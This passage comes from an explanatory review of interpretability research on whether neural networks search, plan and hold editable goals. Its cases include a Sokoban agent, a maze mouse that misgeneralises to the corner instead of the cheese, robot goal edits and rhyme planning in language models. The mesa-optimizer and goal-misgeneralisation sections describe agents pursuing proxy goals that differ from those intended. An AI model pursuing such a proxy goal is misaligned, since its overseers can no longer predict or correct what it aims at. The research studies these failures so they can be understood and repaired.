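In this example, down-then-right and right-then-down are equally good, so the "down" and "right" channels start with similar values at the box. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that "down" starts at 0.52 and "right" at 0.48, and that each round adds the gap between them to the higher value and subtracts it from the lower. The values become 0.56 and 0.44, then 0.68 and 0.32, then 1.04 and −0.04. The gap triples every round, so a tiny lead soon decides the route. The real calculation is more complicated, but when the researchers cut the weights through which the two directions suppress each other, both routes stayed active.

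They ran a similar test on how the network erases dead ends. In one level, the route back from the target ran upwards, turned, and hit a wall. Negative numbers then spread back to the last junction, where the network took the other branch and connected with the box. When the researchers made the numbers at the wall positive, the network drew its route through the wall. Across cases from 512 levels, the same change prevented the erasure 85.1 per cent of the time in the long-term channels, but only 48.9 per cent in the short-term ones, where negative numbers also have other uses.

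To check that the path channels carry the plan from one move to the next, Taufeeque and colleagues wiped their stored contents and let the network recalculate them from the current picture. This lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, while wiping the 37 remaining channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent. The number of channels wiped doesn't fully explain the difference, since wiping 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered the share by 41.3 per cent.

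The procedure doesn't seem to be an accident of one training run. The researchers trained four more networks from different random starting weights and labelled their channels automatically. All four had short-term and long-term path channels and similar weights for extending routes, and most had the clear winner-takes-all pattern. In the main network, that pattern was complete after 19 million of the 2 billion training steps. Wentworth suggests that people should start retargeting a model while its search is only partly formed. Here they would have had less than one per cent of training in which to do it.

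Understanding the procedure also let the researchers repair a failure. The network had trained on boards of 10 by 10 squares, including the outer walls. On much larger boards, its routes faded after 10 to 15 squares. When the researchers multiplied the weights that maintain and extend the routes by 1.2, the routes grew further and the network solved a 40 by 40 level. The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but according to its appendix, 1.2 worked and the plan got stuck in a loop at 1.4.

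Some of the agent's behaviour is still unexplained. It sometimes moves one box part of the way, works on a second, and returns to the first, and Taufeeque and colleagues don't know how it decides when to switch. Moving an obstacle or the agent by one square can also change the plan for no apparent reason.

### Does it compare alternatives?

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively concluded that the DRC does not search. They defined search as generating several plans or parts of plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes, and selecting the one with the highest value. They saw the network change its plan, but did not find two plans represented at once or any number that measured how good a plan was. The levels on which the network needed more thinking time were also not the ones on which A* had to examine more positions.

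The path channels supply most of what was missing. They can hold two routes at once, and the strength of each route's arrows decides between them. Supporting the third claim in the first section, that a network compares alternatives, requires evidence that making the losing option look better reverses the decision. One of the 2025 experiments comes close to this. In a level with routes of 7 and 13 squares, Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with both routes partly drawn, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route, whose arrows arrived with more strength. When they left the longer route three squares short and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter one. This was a single handmade level, but it shows that the network compares the strength of the arrows, not the length of the routes. Short routes usually win because they connect first.

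Like A*, the DRC also uses its results so far to choose what to try next. When a route hits a wall, the network extends another branch instead. No one has shown that Leela's network does this. The DRC's process counts as search in the broad sense used here, but it has no list of candidates and never calculates a total score for a finished plan. Those differences help to explain why the 2024 study did not find it.

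### Do other agents plan in this way?

The DRC's design makes this kind of planning easier. Its channels have the same shape as the board, it applies the same weights at every square, and routes in Sokoban have obvious starting points at both ends. Bush and colleagues think the network learned a method that suits this particular game. They also found signs of planning in DRCs with other arrangements of layers and ticks, in a DRC that plays a simple version of Pac-Man, and in a Sokoban-playing ResNet, a standard image network without recurrence. They say it is unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. The detailed account of path channels covers only DRCs that play Sokoban.

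In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (October 2026), Du and Chung returned to the Sokoban agent but did not test any new ones. They gave the trained agent to six language-model agents acting as researchers and asked them whether the Sokoban agent forms internal plans. The AI researchers proposed experiments, ran them and read one another's results, without access to the web. Du and Chung had divided the findings of Bush and colleagues, one of whom was Chung, into 11 parts. The AI researchers rediscovered 8.33 of these on average, or 75.8 per cent, compared with between 6.1 and 19.2 per cent for other automated research systems.

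Bush and colleagues had published their results in 2025, so the language models may have seen them in training. But some of the weaker systems used the same models, so memory alone can't explain why those systems did worse. The automated researchers were better at finding what probes could read than at changing the agent's plans, and they missed that routes grow from both ends. The weaker systems often chose unsuitable things to probe for at the start and never recovered. Bush and colleagues succeeded partly because they correctly guessed that the plan would be a map, not a list. Automated researchers would also have trouble choosing what to probe for in a less familiar network, where nobody knows what form a plan would take.

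### Is it a mesa-optimizer?

Taufeeque and colleagues say their work shows that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. They specify "agentic" because earlier research had used "mesa-optimizer" for transformers that fit a line to data within a forward pass, which involves no actions. In their view, the path channels work like a value function, a measure of how good each move would be. Targets produce positive values and obstacles produce negative ones, and the network moves in the direction with the higher value.

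They also point out that these values differ from the training reward. The agent lost 0.1 reward for every step, but the strength of its arrows doesn't depend on a route's length, which is why they could make it prefer a 13-square route to a 7-square one. The difference is harmless in ordinary levels, where the shorter route nearly always connects first. Still, it is a small, well-understood case of a network choosing by a standard that matched the reward in training but can differ from it elsewhere.

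The DRC meets the first half of the definition, since it does search. It meets the second half, which requires an objective that the system represents explicitly, less clearly. The arrows measure how promising a push is for getting boxes to targets, but no separate part of the network specifies that boxes should go to targets. That purpose is spread across the weights that start routes at boxes, those that start routes at targets, and those that join the routes. The DRC better fits Colognese and Jose's broader definition, in which an objective is whatever criterion a mechanism uses to select actions.

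Bush and colleagues found evidence that the process is automatic. When they showed the network levels with no agent on the board, where no action could have any effect and no reward was possible, it still formed routes from the boxes to the targets, though in some levels it later erased them.

### Changing a plan and changing a goal

The interventions that sent the agent the long way round changed its plan but not its goal. The researchers counted only the cases in which the agent still put every box on a target, and they had to suppress the short route at every step. In the 2024 experiments, when the researchers imposed a worse plan and then stopped intervening, the network usually found a better one and followed it.

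With retargeting, people would instead change the goal once, and the network would find its own plan for reaching it. The DRC can do this to a limited extent, because every level puts the targets somewhere new and the same procedure finds routes to them. The target locations are therefore a goal input, like the choice between towns G and D in the route planner, but the experimenter changes them by changing the board. Inside the network, eight channels mostly mark where the targets are, though some also mark boxes or the agent. Editing these channels might send a box to an ordinary square, but none of these studies reports trying it. The edit might fail, because the picture of the board feeds into every layer at every tick and would keep restarting routes from the real targets.

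It would be much harder to give the agent a different kind of goal, such as keeping every box as far from the targets as possible or visiting each corner of the room without moving anything. The network has no input for such a goal, and most of its machinery would be of little use. The weights that extend a route encode what happens when the agent pushes a box, and the network prioritizes routes for boxes over routes for the agent. On the scale from the first section, the DRC satisfies the third claim, satisfies the fourth only for the locations of targets, and falls well short of the general-purpose search in the fifth.

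This is roughly what Shah expected of a search whose goal never changes. The network takes as input the destinations, which were different in every level, but training left the fixed goal of pushing boxes onto them mixed in with the rest of the calculation.

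## Can a network's goal be located and changed?

Bush and colleagues changed the Sokoban agent's plans but not its goal. In 2023, researchers made the first direct attempt to change a goal, using a network that steers a mouse through mazes. They chose this network because it behaved as if it had learned the wrong goal.

### The mouse and the cheese

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded the mouse for reaching cheese that was always in the top-right corner. The reward fitted two goals equally well, reaching the cheese and reaching the corner, as with the red doors in the first section. When the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse went to the corner. The experiment became the standard example of goal misgeneralisation, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a version of it to test training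 methods.

To check that such a failure is competent, Langosco and colleagues compared how probable an agent's path in a small grid world would be if it were pursuing some reward with how probable it would be if it were following a fixed rule with no aim. The probability that the agent was pursuing a reward was above 99.9 per cent for one that walked reliably to the goal's old location, and about 7 per cent for one that had memorised a route and got stuck when it started somewhere new. The test uses only behaviour, and the researchers say that it does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation.

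Behaviour often leaves the goal unclear. In the game CoinRun, an agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end still ran there when the coin was placed elsewhere, and usually ignored the coin. It might have learned to move right, or to reach the wall at the end. When the researchers made that wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, so "move right" fits better. But the network also has a critic, which estimates future reward and helps to train the part that chooses actions. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall. A researcher who looked for the agent's goal in the critic, which is a sensible place to start, would therefore find a goal that the agent wasn't pursuing.

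More varied training helps, though how much variety is enough depends on the task. Placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of CoinRun levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later collected them everywhere. The mouse needed more variety. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of networks with the cheese in larger and larger regions around the corner, and the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

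### Changing one number out of 32,768

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied one network from this series, trained with the cheese somewhere in the top-right 5 by 5 squares. It has 3.5 million weights, 15 convolutional layers and no memory from one step to the next. In new mazes it sometimes goes to the cheese, sometimes to the corner, and occasionally to neither.

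The mouse's choice between the cheese and the corner is partly predictable. The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the two separate at some point, which they call the decision square. A simple statistical model that used three distances predicted the choice correctly 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing "cheese". The mouse was more likely to go for cheese that was near the corner, and for cheese that was a short walk from the decision square. The straight-line distance to the cheese also seemed to influence the choice, even after the researchers allowed for the length of the walk. That distance wouldn't affect an agent that simply took the shortest path to its goal.

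Halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid that corresponds roughly to the maze. The researchers inspected them by eye and found 11 whose high values moved when the cheese moved. They then used activation patching to check whether the rest of the network uses these channels to locate the cheese. When they replaced the values in the 11 channels with values from another maze where the cheese was in a different place, the mouse's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes. When the other maze had its cheese in the same place, the move changed in 11 per cent.

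Even a perfect swap wouldn't change the move every time, because the old and new locations often lie in the same direction. The 11 per cent is a bigger problem, because it means the channels also carry information about something else. A second test, averaged over every square in 30 mazes, gave weaker results. The swap changed the action probabilities by 1.26 per cent with cheese in random places and by 0.88 per cent with cheese in the same place. For 11 channels picked at random, the figures were 0.54 and 0.60 per cent. So the cheese's location matters for the chosen channels and not for the random ones, but the chosen channels have more effect even when the cheese hasn't moved. Mini and colleagues suspect they picked unusually influential channels.

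They then tried to steer the mouse directly by changing only one of the network's 32,768 activations (128 × 16 × 16) at this stage. They set it to +5.5 in channel 55, one of the 11, at the grid point that matched the place they wanted the mouse to go. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the chosen place. In other mazes it ignored the edit, much as it sometimes ignores cheese.

To measure this, the researchers removed the cheese and targeted every square of each maze in turn. If the direct path to the target has *n* steps, and the network gives the right move at each step the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the score is

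(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*),

a kind of average probability per step. In 13 by 13 mazes, the mean score was 0.647 for channel 55 alone and 0.695 for a smaller edit to all 11 channels. These are not success rates. With a probability of 0.695 at every step, the mouse would walk a ten-step path without a single wrong move less than 3 per cent of the time, although it could still turn back after a mistake and arrive eventually.

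Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the researchers didn't find. Targets far from the route to the top-right corner were harder to reach. One of the researchers guessed that in the largest mazes an edit to about 11 activations would succeed roughly half the time when the target was the top-left corner and 14 per cent of the time when it was the bottom-right.

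Mini and colleagues conclude that the network's goals are redundant, spread out and dependent on context, and that people can partly change them. It is encouraging for retargeting that such a crude edit works at all in a network that nobody trained to accept it. But the edit only adds an attraction without removing the pull of the corner, which is often stronger. When the researchers swapped in activations from mazes with cheese at the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top right.

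### Did they change a goal or a belief?

The team first described this work in a blog post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*. In the comments, a reader asked why they took channel 55 to be part of the mouse's motivation, when it might just record where the cheese is. If so, the edit makes the network respond as if there were cheese somewhere else, rather than giving the mouse a new goal.

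In another experiment, the researchers ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and called the result a cheese vector. Subtracting this vector as the mouse moved around made it much less likely to go to the cheese, and often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Adding the vector had no noticeable effect, which makes sense if the network already detects the cheese well. The vector also worked in other mazes, but only when the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the original maze. A vector that reduced a general attraction to cheese should have worked wherever the cheese was.

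One team member replied that "motivation" must ultimately consist of simple computations. By "cheese-seeking motivation" the team meant whatever part of the computation draws the mouse towards a place that normally contains cheese, so changing that place changes the motivation. Another member said the channels aren't interchangeable, because some seem to make the mouse more likely to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions, which channels that only recorded the cheese's location wouldn't do.

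For this mouse, the disagreement is mostly about words, since the network does little with the cheese's location except go there. The reader's next point matters more for the proposal. An agent that makes complicated plans can use one belief in many ways, so someone who edits the belief can't be sure what the agent will do. A driver who wrongly believes that the airport has moved will go to the wrong place to catch a flight, but may also avoid that area because of the traffic. Changing what the driver wants would require changing something other than the driver's beliefs about where things are. The author agreed, and doubted that retargeting the search would be very practical for artificial general intelligence. The team was more interested in how training produces motivations.

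### Many drives or one goal?

Alex Turner, who supervised the project, had developed a theory of this with Quintin Pope, called shard theory. According to the theory, reinforcement learning doesn't usually give an agent one goal. Each reward strengthens the computations that led to it, in the situation where they were active, so the agent ends up with many drives, or "shards", that different situations trigger. On this view, the mouse has something like a cheese drive, which is strongest when cheese is close by or near the corner, and a corner drive that takes over elsewhere, and people couldn't simply insert a new goal into either one.

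The 5 by 5 network is a good test of the theory that training simply selects the goal that earns the most reward. The cheese could be on any free square in the corner region, so the mouse had to find it there to earn the reward. If the theory were right, this mouse should always go to the cheese. It didn't, and Turner's team presented this as a refutation of very confident versions of the theory. A reader answered that hardly anyone holds them, since everyone accepts that a network's design also influences what it learns.

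There is some evidence that the drives are separate inside the network. The researchers also made a "top-right vector" by comparing each maze with a version whose path reached further into the corner. Adding it drew the mouse towards the corner. Adding it while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects. However, subtracting the top-right vector didn't weaken the attraction to the corner.

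Critics of shard theory reply that a small network without memory may be a poor guide to more capable agents. The mouse can't notice that it heads for the corner in one maze and for the cheese in a similar one. An agent that could reflect on its choices might see that pursuing conflicting drives wasted effort, and settle on a consistent way of trading them off. People do this to some extent when they adopt an explicit goal and resist impulses that get in its way. Whether artificial agents will do the same is an open question. If they did, it would help retargeting only if the result were one goal that the agent's search took as an input, because an agent could be perfectly consistent while its preferences remained spread through the whole network.

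Behaviour can be quite consistent even in simple agents. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to find objects such as a red cross or a black ring. Most of the agents trained on one object and then on another. The researchers then gave each agent a choice between two objects, for all 276 pairs that they could make from 24 objects, some in colours and shapes that no agent had met in training. If each object has a score, the simplest rule is that an agent chooses A over B with probability

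1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*a* − *b*))),

where *a* and *b* are the two scores. A lead of 1 gives A a 73 per cent chance. For pairs left out when they fitted the scores, the rule correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.7 per cent of cases.

The scores reflected the agents' whole training history. Agents still valued features of their first goal after training on the second, and a feature that both goals shared held back the learning of new ones. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which training stops raising an object's value once it is high enough. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that training stops at a value of 2 and that colour and shape contribute equally. An agent trained on red crosses ends up with 1 for red and 1 for cross. If it then trains on red rings, they already have a value of 1 because they are red, so the second stage adds only 0.5 to red and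 0.5 to ring. A red ring is now worth 2, but a red cross is worth 2.5, so the agent would choose its old goal over its new one. In the real agents, some features count for more than others, and shape usually matters more than colour.

These results partly support the critics, because one list of scores predicts most of what each agent does. But Brown and Young studied only behaviour, and their results give no evidence that the network stores such a list. They also give a reason to want to edit goals directly, since some of an agent's old goal is likely to survive if people try to replace it with further training.

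### Goal edits since 2025

The recent experiments with the clearest numbers use robot models that learn mainly by imitating demonstrations, not from rewards. In *Editing the Goal*, Perales Valdes and Garg (2026) tested π0.5, a model that uses camera images and a written instruction to move a robot arm, here in simulation. In one scene with two black bowls, the instruction tells the robot to move the bowl that is on the stove to a plate. The researchers left the instruction unchanged and edited the model's activations at the word "stove". They split these activations into thousands of features, switched off 16 associated with "stove" and switched on 16 associated with "wooden cabinet", where the other bowl was. The robot then moved the cabinet bowl in all 20 trials. Switching on random features instead never had this effect.

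The same kind of edit worked in at least 16 of 20 trials in five of six scenes, and in 8 of 20 in the sixth. Random features worked surprisingly often in one scene, in up to 14 trials. A simpler method, adding the average difference between the two words' activations, worked in 8 to 10 of 10 trials at double strength. When an edit failed, the robot usually completed its original task, so the edits rarely left it unable to act.

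These edits redirect the robot much more reliably than Mini and colleagues redirected the mouse, but the problem was easier. The robot takes its goal as a written input, and the most successful edits came right after the first layer, where changing the activations is much like changing the word. The researchers also picked scenes in which the robot depends on its instructions. In one of the two sets of tasks, it succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts with no instruction.

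Replacing the activations at the goal word redirected the robot up to layer 6 of 18 (counting from 0) when the instructions differed in where the object was, and only up to layer 2 when they differed in which object to pick up. Also replacing the activations for the rest of the instruction and the camera images redirected it up to layer 13. By the middle of the network, then, the goal has spread from the word into the model's representation of the scene. *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model* (2026), which studies another robot model, also describes the goal as spread over many tokens.

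In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict the actions of agents that visited coloured locations in a set order, without giving the models the agents' goals. Probes could still identify which location an agent was heading for. For each location, the researchers then trained a small adjustment to the model's activations, keeping its weights fixed. They could change the model's goal by switching between these adjustments, and got it to visit locations in new orders and in longer sequences than it had seen in training, with a high success rate.

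The adjustments worked best in the middle of the model, although probes could read the destination all the way to the last layers. By those last layers, the model has probably already turned the destination into a next action, so changing a goal where it is easiest to read may not work well. The researchers trained each adjustment on examples of the behaviour they wanted, which makes the experiment a weaker test of retargeting because some of the skill may be in the adjustment rather than the model. People also chose every destination, so the model never had an overall goal to replace.

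A reinforcement-learning agent that takes its goal as an input poses a different problem. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), researchers altered a patch of the environment so that the agent's internal representation of it matched that of the goal. The agent was strongly attracted to the patch and often detoured through it, even when it went on to reach the real goal. It seems to head for whatever it represents most similarly to its goal. Anyone retargeting such an agent would need to know what else it represents similarly to the new goal.

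### What a full demonstration would have to show

An edit that retargets a cheese-seeking mouse to a red gem should specify the gem and leave the network to work out where it is. If the gem moves, the mouse should follow it without a new edit. The edits to channel 55 fail this test because they specify a location. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) has a useful design for checking this in robot models. It compares cases where only the object changes, cases where only the location changes, and cases where both change. For the mouse, researchers should also check that the network still represents the cheese's position correctly. Otherwise, the edit may only have made the network mistake the gem for cheese.

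The retargeted mouse should be about as good at finding gems as a mouse trained to find them. Perales Valdes and Garg made a similar comparison between the edited robot and an unedited one given the new instruction. The mouse should also stop pursuing its old goals, even in mazes where it would be most likely to pursue them, such as one with cheese beside the mouse and the gem at the bottom left. The researchers should set the strength of the edit before testing it on new mazes, and compare the edit with random edits of the same size.

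If training ever rewarded the mouse for finding gems, the edit may only switch between two habits that the network already had. That could be useful, but developers who retarget an AI want it to pursue something that its training did not reliably instil. Arghal and colleagues point out that experiments on behaviour can identify an agent's goal only under strong assumptions, for example that the agent pursues its goal as well as possible and generalises perfectly. Researchers would therefore need to trace how the edit affects the mouse's choices.

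Researchers would also need evidence that the network searches. Some mazes should be too hard for the mouse to solve by reflexively turning towards red pixels. Researchers should also find at least one route that the network evaluated and rejected, and show that the new goal changed how the routes compared. The Sokoban agent comes closest to meeting this last requirement, but nobody has yet given it a new kind of goal.

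## Do language models plan ahead, and where?

The mouse, the Sokoban agent and Leela each learned a single game. Language models perform more varied tasks, so a search that accepts new goals would be more useful to them. But we can't tell from a good answer how far ahead the model looked. For example, when a model writes the second line of a rhyming couplet, it could choose the rhyme first and write a line that leads to it, or it could start the line before choosing a rhyme and find one when it reaches the end.

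Choosing the rhyme first would be latent planning, which is planning that a language model does in its activations without writing it down. Many newer models also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so part of their planning may be in the text.

### Why decoding a future word is not enough

Researchers often look for a plan by testing whether a model's present activations predict later words. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) had two models generate random samples and measured how much of the variation in later tokens their activations could predict. Activations at almost every layer predicted some of it, which the paper took as a sign of planning. The predictions got much worse for tokens further ahead, and much better as more of the model's own output accumulated. But many sequences become easier to predict once they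 settle into a pattern, whether or not the model planned the next item.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give a simpler counterexample. A model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on has nothing to plan, yet a probe could probably read many of its future outputs in advance. They say that a model is planning only if it has a representation of a later word or concept that meets two conditions:

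1. The representation causes the model to write that word later (forward planning).
2. The representation causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning).

In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two words later. This meets the first condition. But the word "is" would come next whatever the capital was, so the model probably didn't use its early representation of "Austin" to choose that word.

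The second condition corresponds to look-ahead, the second claim in the first section, because it requires the model to change its present choice to suit a later step. Neither condition requires the model to compare alternatives.

### "An accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen tested the two conditions on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" because the word after it will be "accountant". Before "bookkeeper", it would be "a". The model therefore has to choose the article based on a word it hasn't written yet.

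They studied five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights. To see what the models represent, they used transcoders, much as Lin and colleagues did for Leela. Transcoders are extra networks that approximate each block of neurons with a set of features. This let them trace which features influence which others, and which influence the output.

In the 14-billion-weight model, the words about financial records activate features for "accountant", which activate other features that promote "an". When the researchers set the "accountant" features to zero in cases the model had got right, the probability of "an" fell. When they multiplied such features by five in cases a model had got wrong, the probability rose sharply. Multiplying random features did not help. The same edits had almost no effect on sentences that needed "a", probably because "a" is the more common article and the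 models write it by default.

These results have two possible explanations that don't involve planning. The "accountant" features might promote "an" directly because the two words often occur together. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the edits while holding every other feature fixed, so that only direct effects could reach the output. The edits had much less effect, so most of the influence must pass through intermediate features. The model might also treat "an accountant" as a single long word. To address this, they used another task, in which the model reads "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" and has to continue with "is 1" rather than "are 1". They found similar planning features there, and a model is much less likely to store "is 1 dog" as a unit.

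Performance improved with size. The two smallest models always wrote "a". The middle two wrote "an" some of the time, and the largest wrote it in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed it. On the dog problems, the smaller models could work out the answer but still wrote things like "there are 1 dog". They could compute the later word but didn't use it to choose the earlier one, so they met one of the two conditions but not the other. In the middle-sized models, far fewer planning features were active when they got "an" wrong than when they got it right.

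This is good evidence of planning, but the plan covers only the next two words.

### The rabbit and the habit

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a longer plan in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked it for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise, looking for a word that fit both the rhyme and the subject only when it reached the end of the line.

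Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The sound of "grab it" activated features for words that rhyme with it, which in turn activated the "rabbit" and "habit" features. The "rabbit" features then influenced the line as the model wrote it. For example, they activated features for comparisons, which raised the probability of the word "like".

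When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote lines ending in "habit", such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". The comparison to a rabbit was gone, as the second condition requires. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers also added features for "rabbit" or "green", which the model had not been considering, and the line ended with the added word 70 per cent of the time. For example, the model originally followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light" with "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". When the researchers tried the edit at different tokens in the carrot couplet, it worked only at the line break.

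This is one of the more encouraging results for retargeting. The researchers changed a target inside a language model, and the model wrote a sensible line to reach the new one. But the target was only a subgoal, like Sacramento on the drive to Seattle. The user had asked for a rhyme, and "green" doesn't rhyme with "light", so the edit interfered with the model's larger task. The experiment doesn't show whether or where the model represents that task as a goal.

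The experiment is also only partial evidence of search. The model represents two candidates and uses one when researchers suppress the other, but it could do this without ever comparing them, as with Leela's two lines of play.

Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their features may have missed planned words in the rest, or the model may not always plan. They say that their method gave satisfying explanations for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are the successes. The study shows that this model can plan a line of verse, but not how often it plans in general.

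### Do open models plan their rhymes?

Haiku's weights are private, so other researchers have looked for the same behaviour in models that anyone can download. They have reached different conclusions.

Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models 985 opening lines. The largest model found an exact rhyme about 60 per cent of the time, but most of the computation behind the rhyme seemed to happen late. The model showed little sign of a plan when it began the second line. Partway through, features that mark the approaching end of a line became active. These features directed attention back to the end of the first line and copied its sound forward, which then influenced the choice of the last word.

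To test for forward planning, they weakened the features for the original rhyme sound at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different sound. The larger models then used the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. To test for backward planning, they took the second lines that a model had written with and without this edit, removed the last word from each, and had the model finish them while they steered it towards the new rhyme. If the line written with the edit had been leading up to the new rhyme, the model should have found that rhyme more easily from it. The model did about equally well from both lines, so although the edit had changed words in the middle of the line, those words didn't prepare for the new ending.

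In a few exceptions, features in the larger models promoted a particular word slightly early, such as "night" before the model wrote "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen added such features to ordinary stories, the models sometimes produced whole phrases that suited the word. These features appeared in only a small minority of couplets, so planning several words ahead was rare even in the 14-billion-weight model.

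Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot prompt to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion weights. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They counted a feature as part of a plan if it promoted a later word and if suppressing it early changed the next word, changed at least one word in between, and removed the later word altogether. No feature met all these criteria, and the features for "habit" affected the output only when the model reached the last word. Gemma therefore seems to have improvised a line that Haiku would have planned.

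Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, came to almost the opposite conclusion, finding evidence of planning in all 23 models they tested. These included Gemma and Qwen models and had between 1 and 32 billion weights. They used a simpler method. To turn a rhyme with "sick" into a rhyme with "pain", they steered the model at one token near the end of the first line, using the average difference in its activations between lines ending in the two sounds. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the original one.

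Steering a model towards a different rhyme often changed the rest of the line as well as the last word. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", one model had written "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards rhymes with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To check whether such lines lead up to their endings, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word and had the model fill in the missing word. Even without the first line, every model chose a word with the right sound more often than chance.

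### At which token is the plan?

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) help explain the disagreement. They investigated which token holds the information about the rhyme in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion weights. A plan for the second line might be stored at the line break, as it was in Haiku, or the model might keep attending to the last word of the first line.

The first experiment used probes to predict the rhyming word from the activations at the line break, about eight tokens before the model wrote it. In ordinary text, a probe predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. In couplets it did much better, and the advantage of the line break over later positions grew with model size in all three families. From these results alone, a researcher might conclude that all the large models plan at the line break.

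Ma and Rui then used activation patching. They ran a model on a line ending in "doom" and replaced its activations at one token with those from the same line ending in "dread". If the model uses the information at that token, the next line it writes should rhyme with "dread" instead of "doom".

Patching the line break worked in only one model, Gemma-3-27B, where it produced the new rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time. In this model, patching the last word of the first line worked in the early layers and stopped working around layer 30, just as patching the line break began to work. The information about the rhyme had moved from the word to the line break, mostly through five attention heads. The other models, including Llama-3.1-70B, also had information about the rhyme at the line break but didn't use it, as patching the line break did almost nothing. Patching the last word worked well in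 all but the smallest of them.

The results rest on only five pairs of prompts, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is too large for the small sample to explain. Maar and colleagues found it too. They could steer effectively at the line break only in Gemma-3-27B and Gemma-2 9B. The reason is still unknown, but it can't be size alone, since the largest Llama model has more than twice as many weights as either Gemma model.

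Ma and Rui's result is weaker evidence of planning than the one for Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues found features for particular words at the line break and showed that these features changed the words leading up to the rhyme. Ma and Rui measured only whether the last word rhymed with the new sound, so Gemma may have copied the sound to the line break for later use without choosing a word.

### Why the results conflict

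Part of the conflict comes from what each group changed. Maar and colleagues' steering worked in every model at the last word of the first line, usually in the lower layers. Changing the activations there is close to changing the word itself, which would affect the rhyme whether the model planned it at the start or looked back at the first line only when it needed one. Ma and Rui's results suggest that most open models look back. Steering at that word is therefore good evidence that the model uses the first line's sound, but weak evidence that it has already chosen an ending.

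The groups also tested backward planning differently. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so the model could predict the rhyme only from clues in the second. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering towards the new rhyme while the model finished each line, and the steering may have been strong enough to hide small differences between the lines. Maar and colleagues' test is probably more sensitive, but a model could pass it without planning. If it ended the line once a rhyming word happened to fit, its last words would also be easy to predict from what came before.

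Findings on the choice between "a" and "an" conflict in a similar way. Maar and colleagues steered models between answers such as "an eye" and "a heart", and the article shifted in the right direction in all 23 models. In Hanna and Ameisen's tests, the smallest models always wrote "a". A shift in the right direction is easier to achieve than a correct answer, and Hanna and Ameisen found weak planning features in models that usually failed. The steering may also have changed the article directly, because the questions used to calculate it had answers that differed in both article and noun.

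The studies provide good evidence that mid-sized open models plan one or two words ahead and that Haiku plans a whole line. The evidence that models with one billion weights plan their couplets is much weaker. None of the studies covers a current frontier model. Hanna and Ameisen suggest a reason why newer models might plan more. When a model learns to predict existing text, the text supplies the correct "an" even if the model would have written "a", so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own outputs does have to continue from its mistakes, so planning ahead helps it more.

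### Plans in computer code

Nainani and colleagues also applied their criteria to short programming problems. They chose 60 that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B could solve, and classified the model as planning on 13 and improvising on 11. The other 36 were unclear. In one problem, the program had to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each pair, which has index 1 in Python. When the model was about to write a comma, a feature that promotes "1" was already active. Suppressing that feature made the model close the bracket instead, and the program then sorted by the wrong item.

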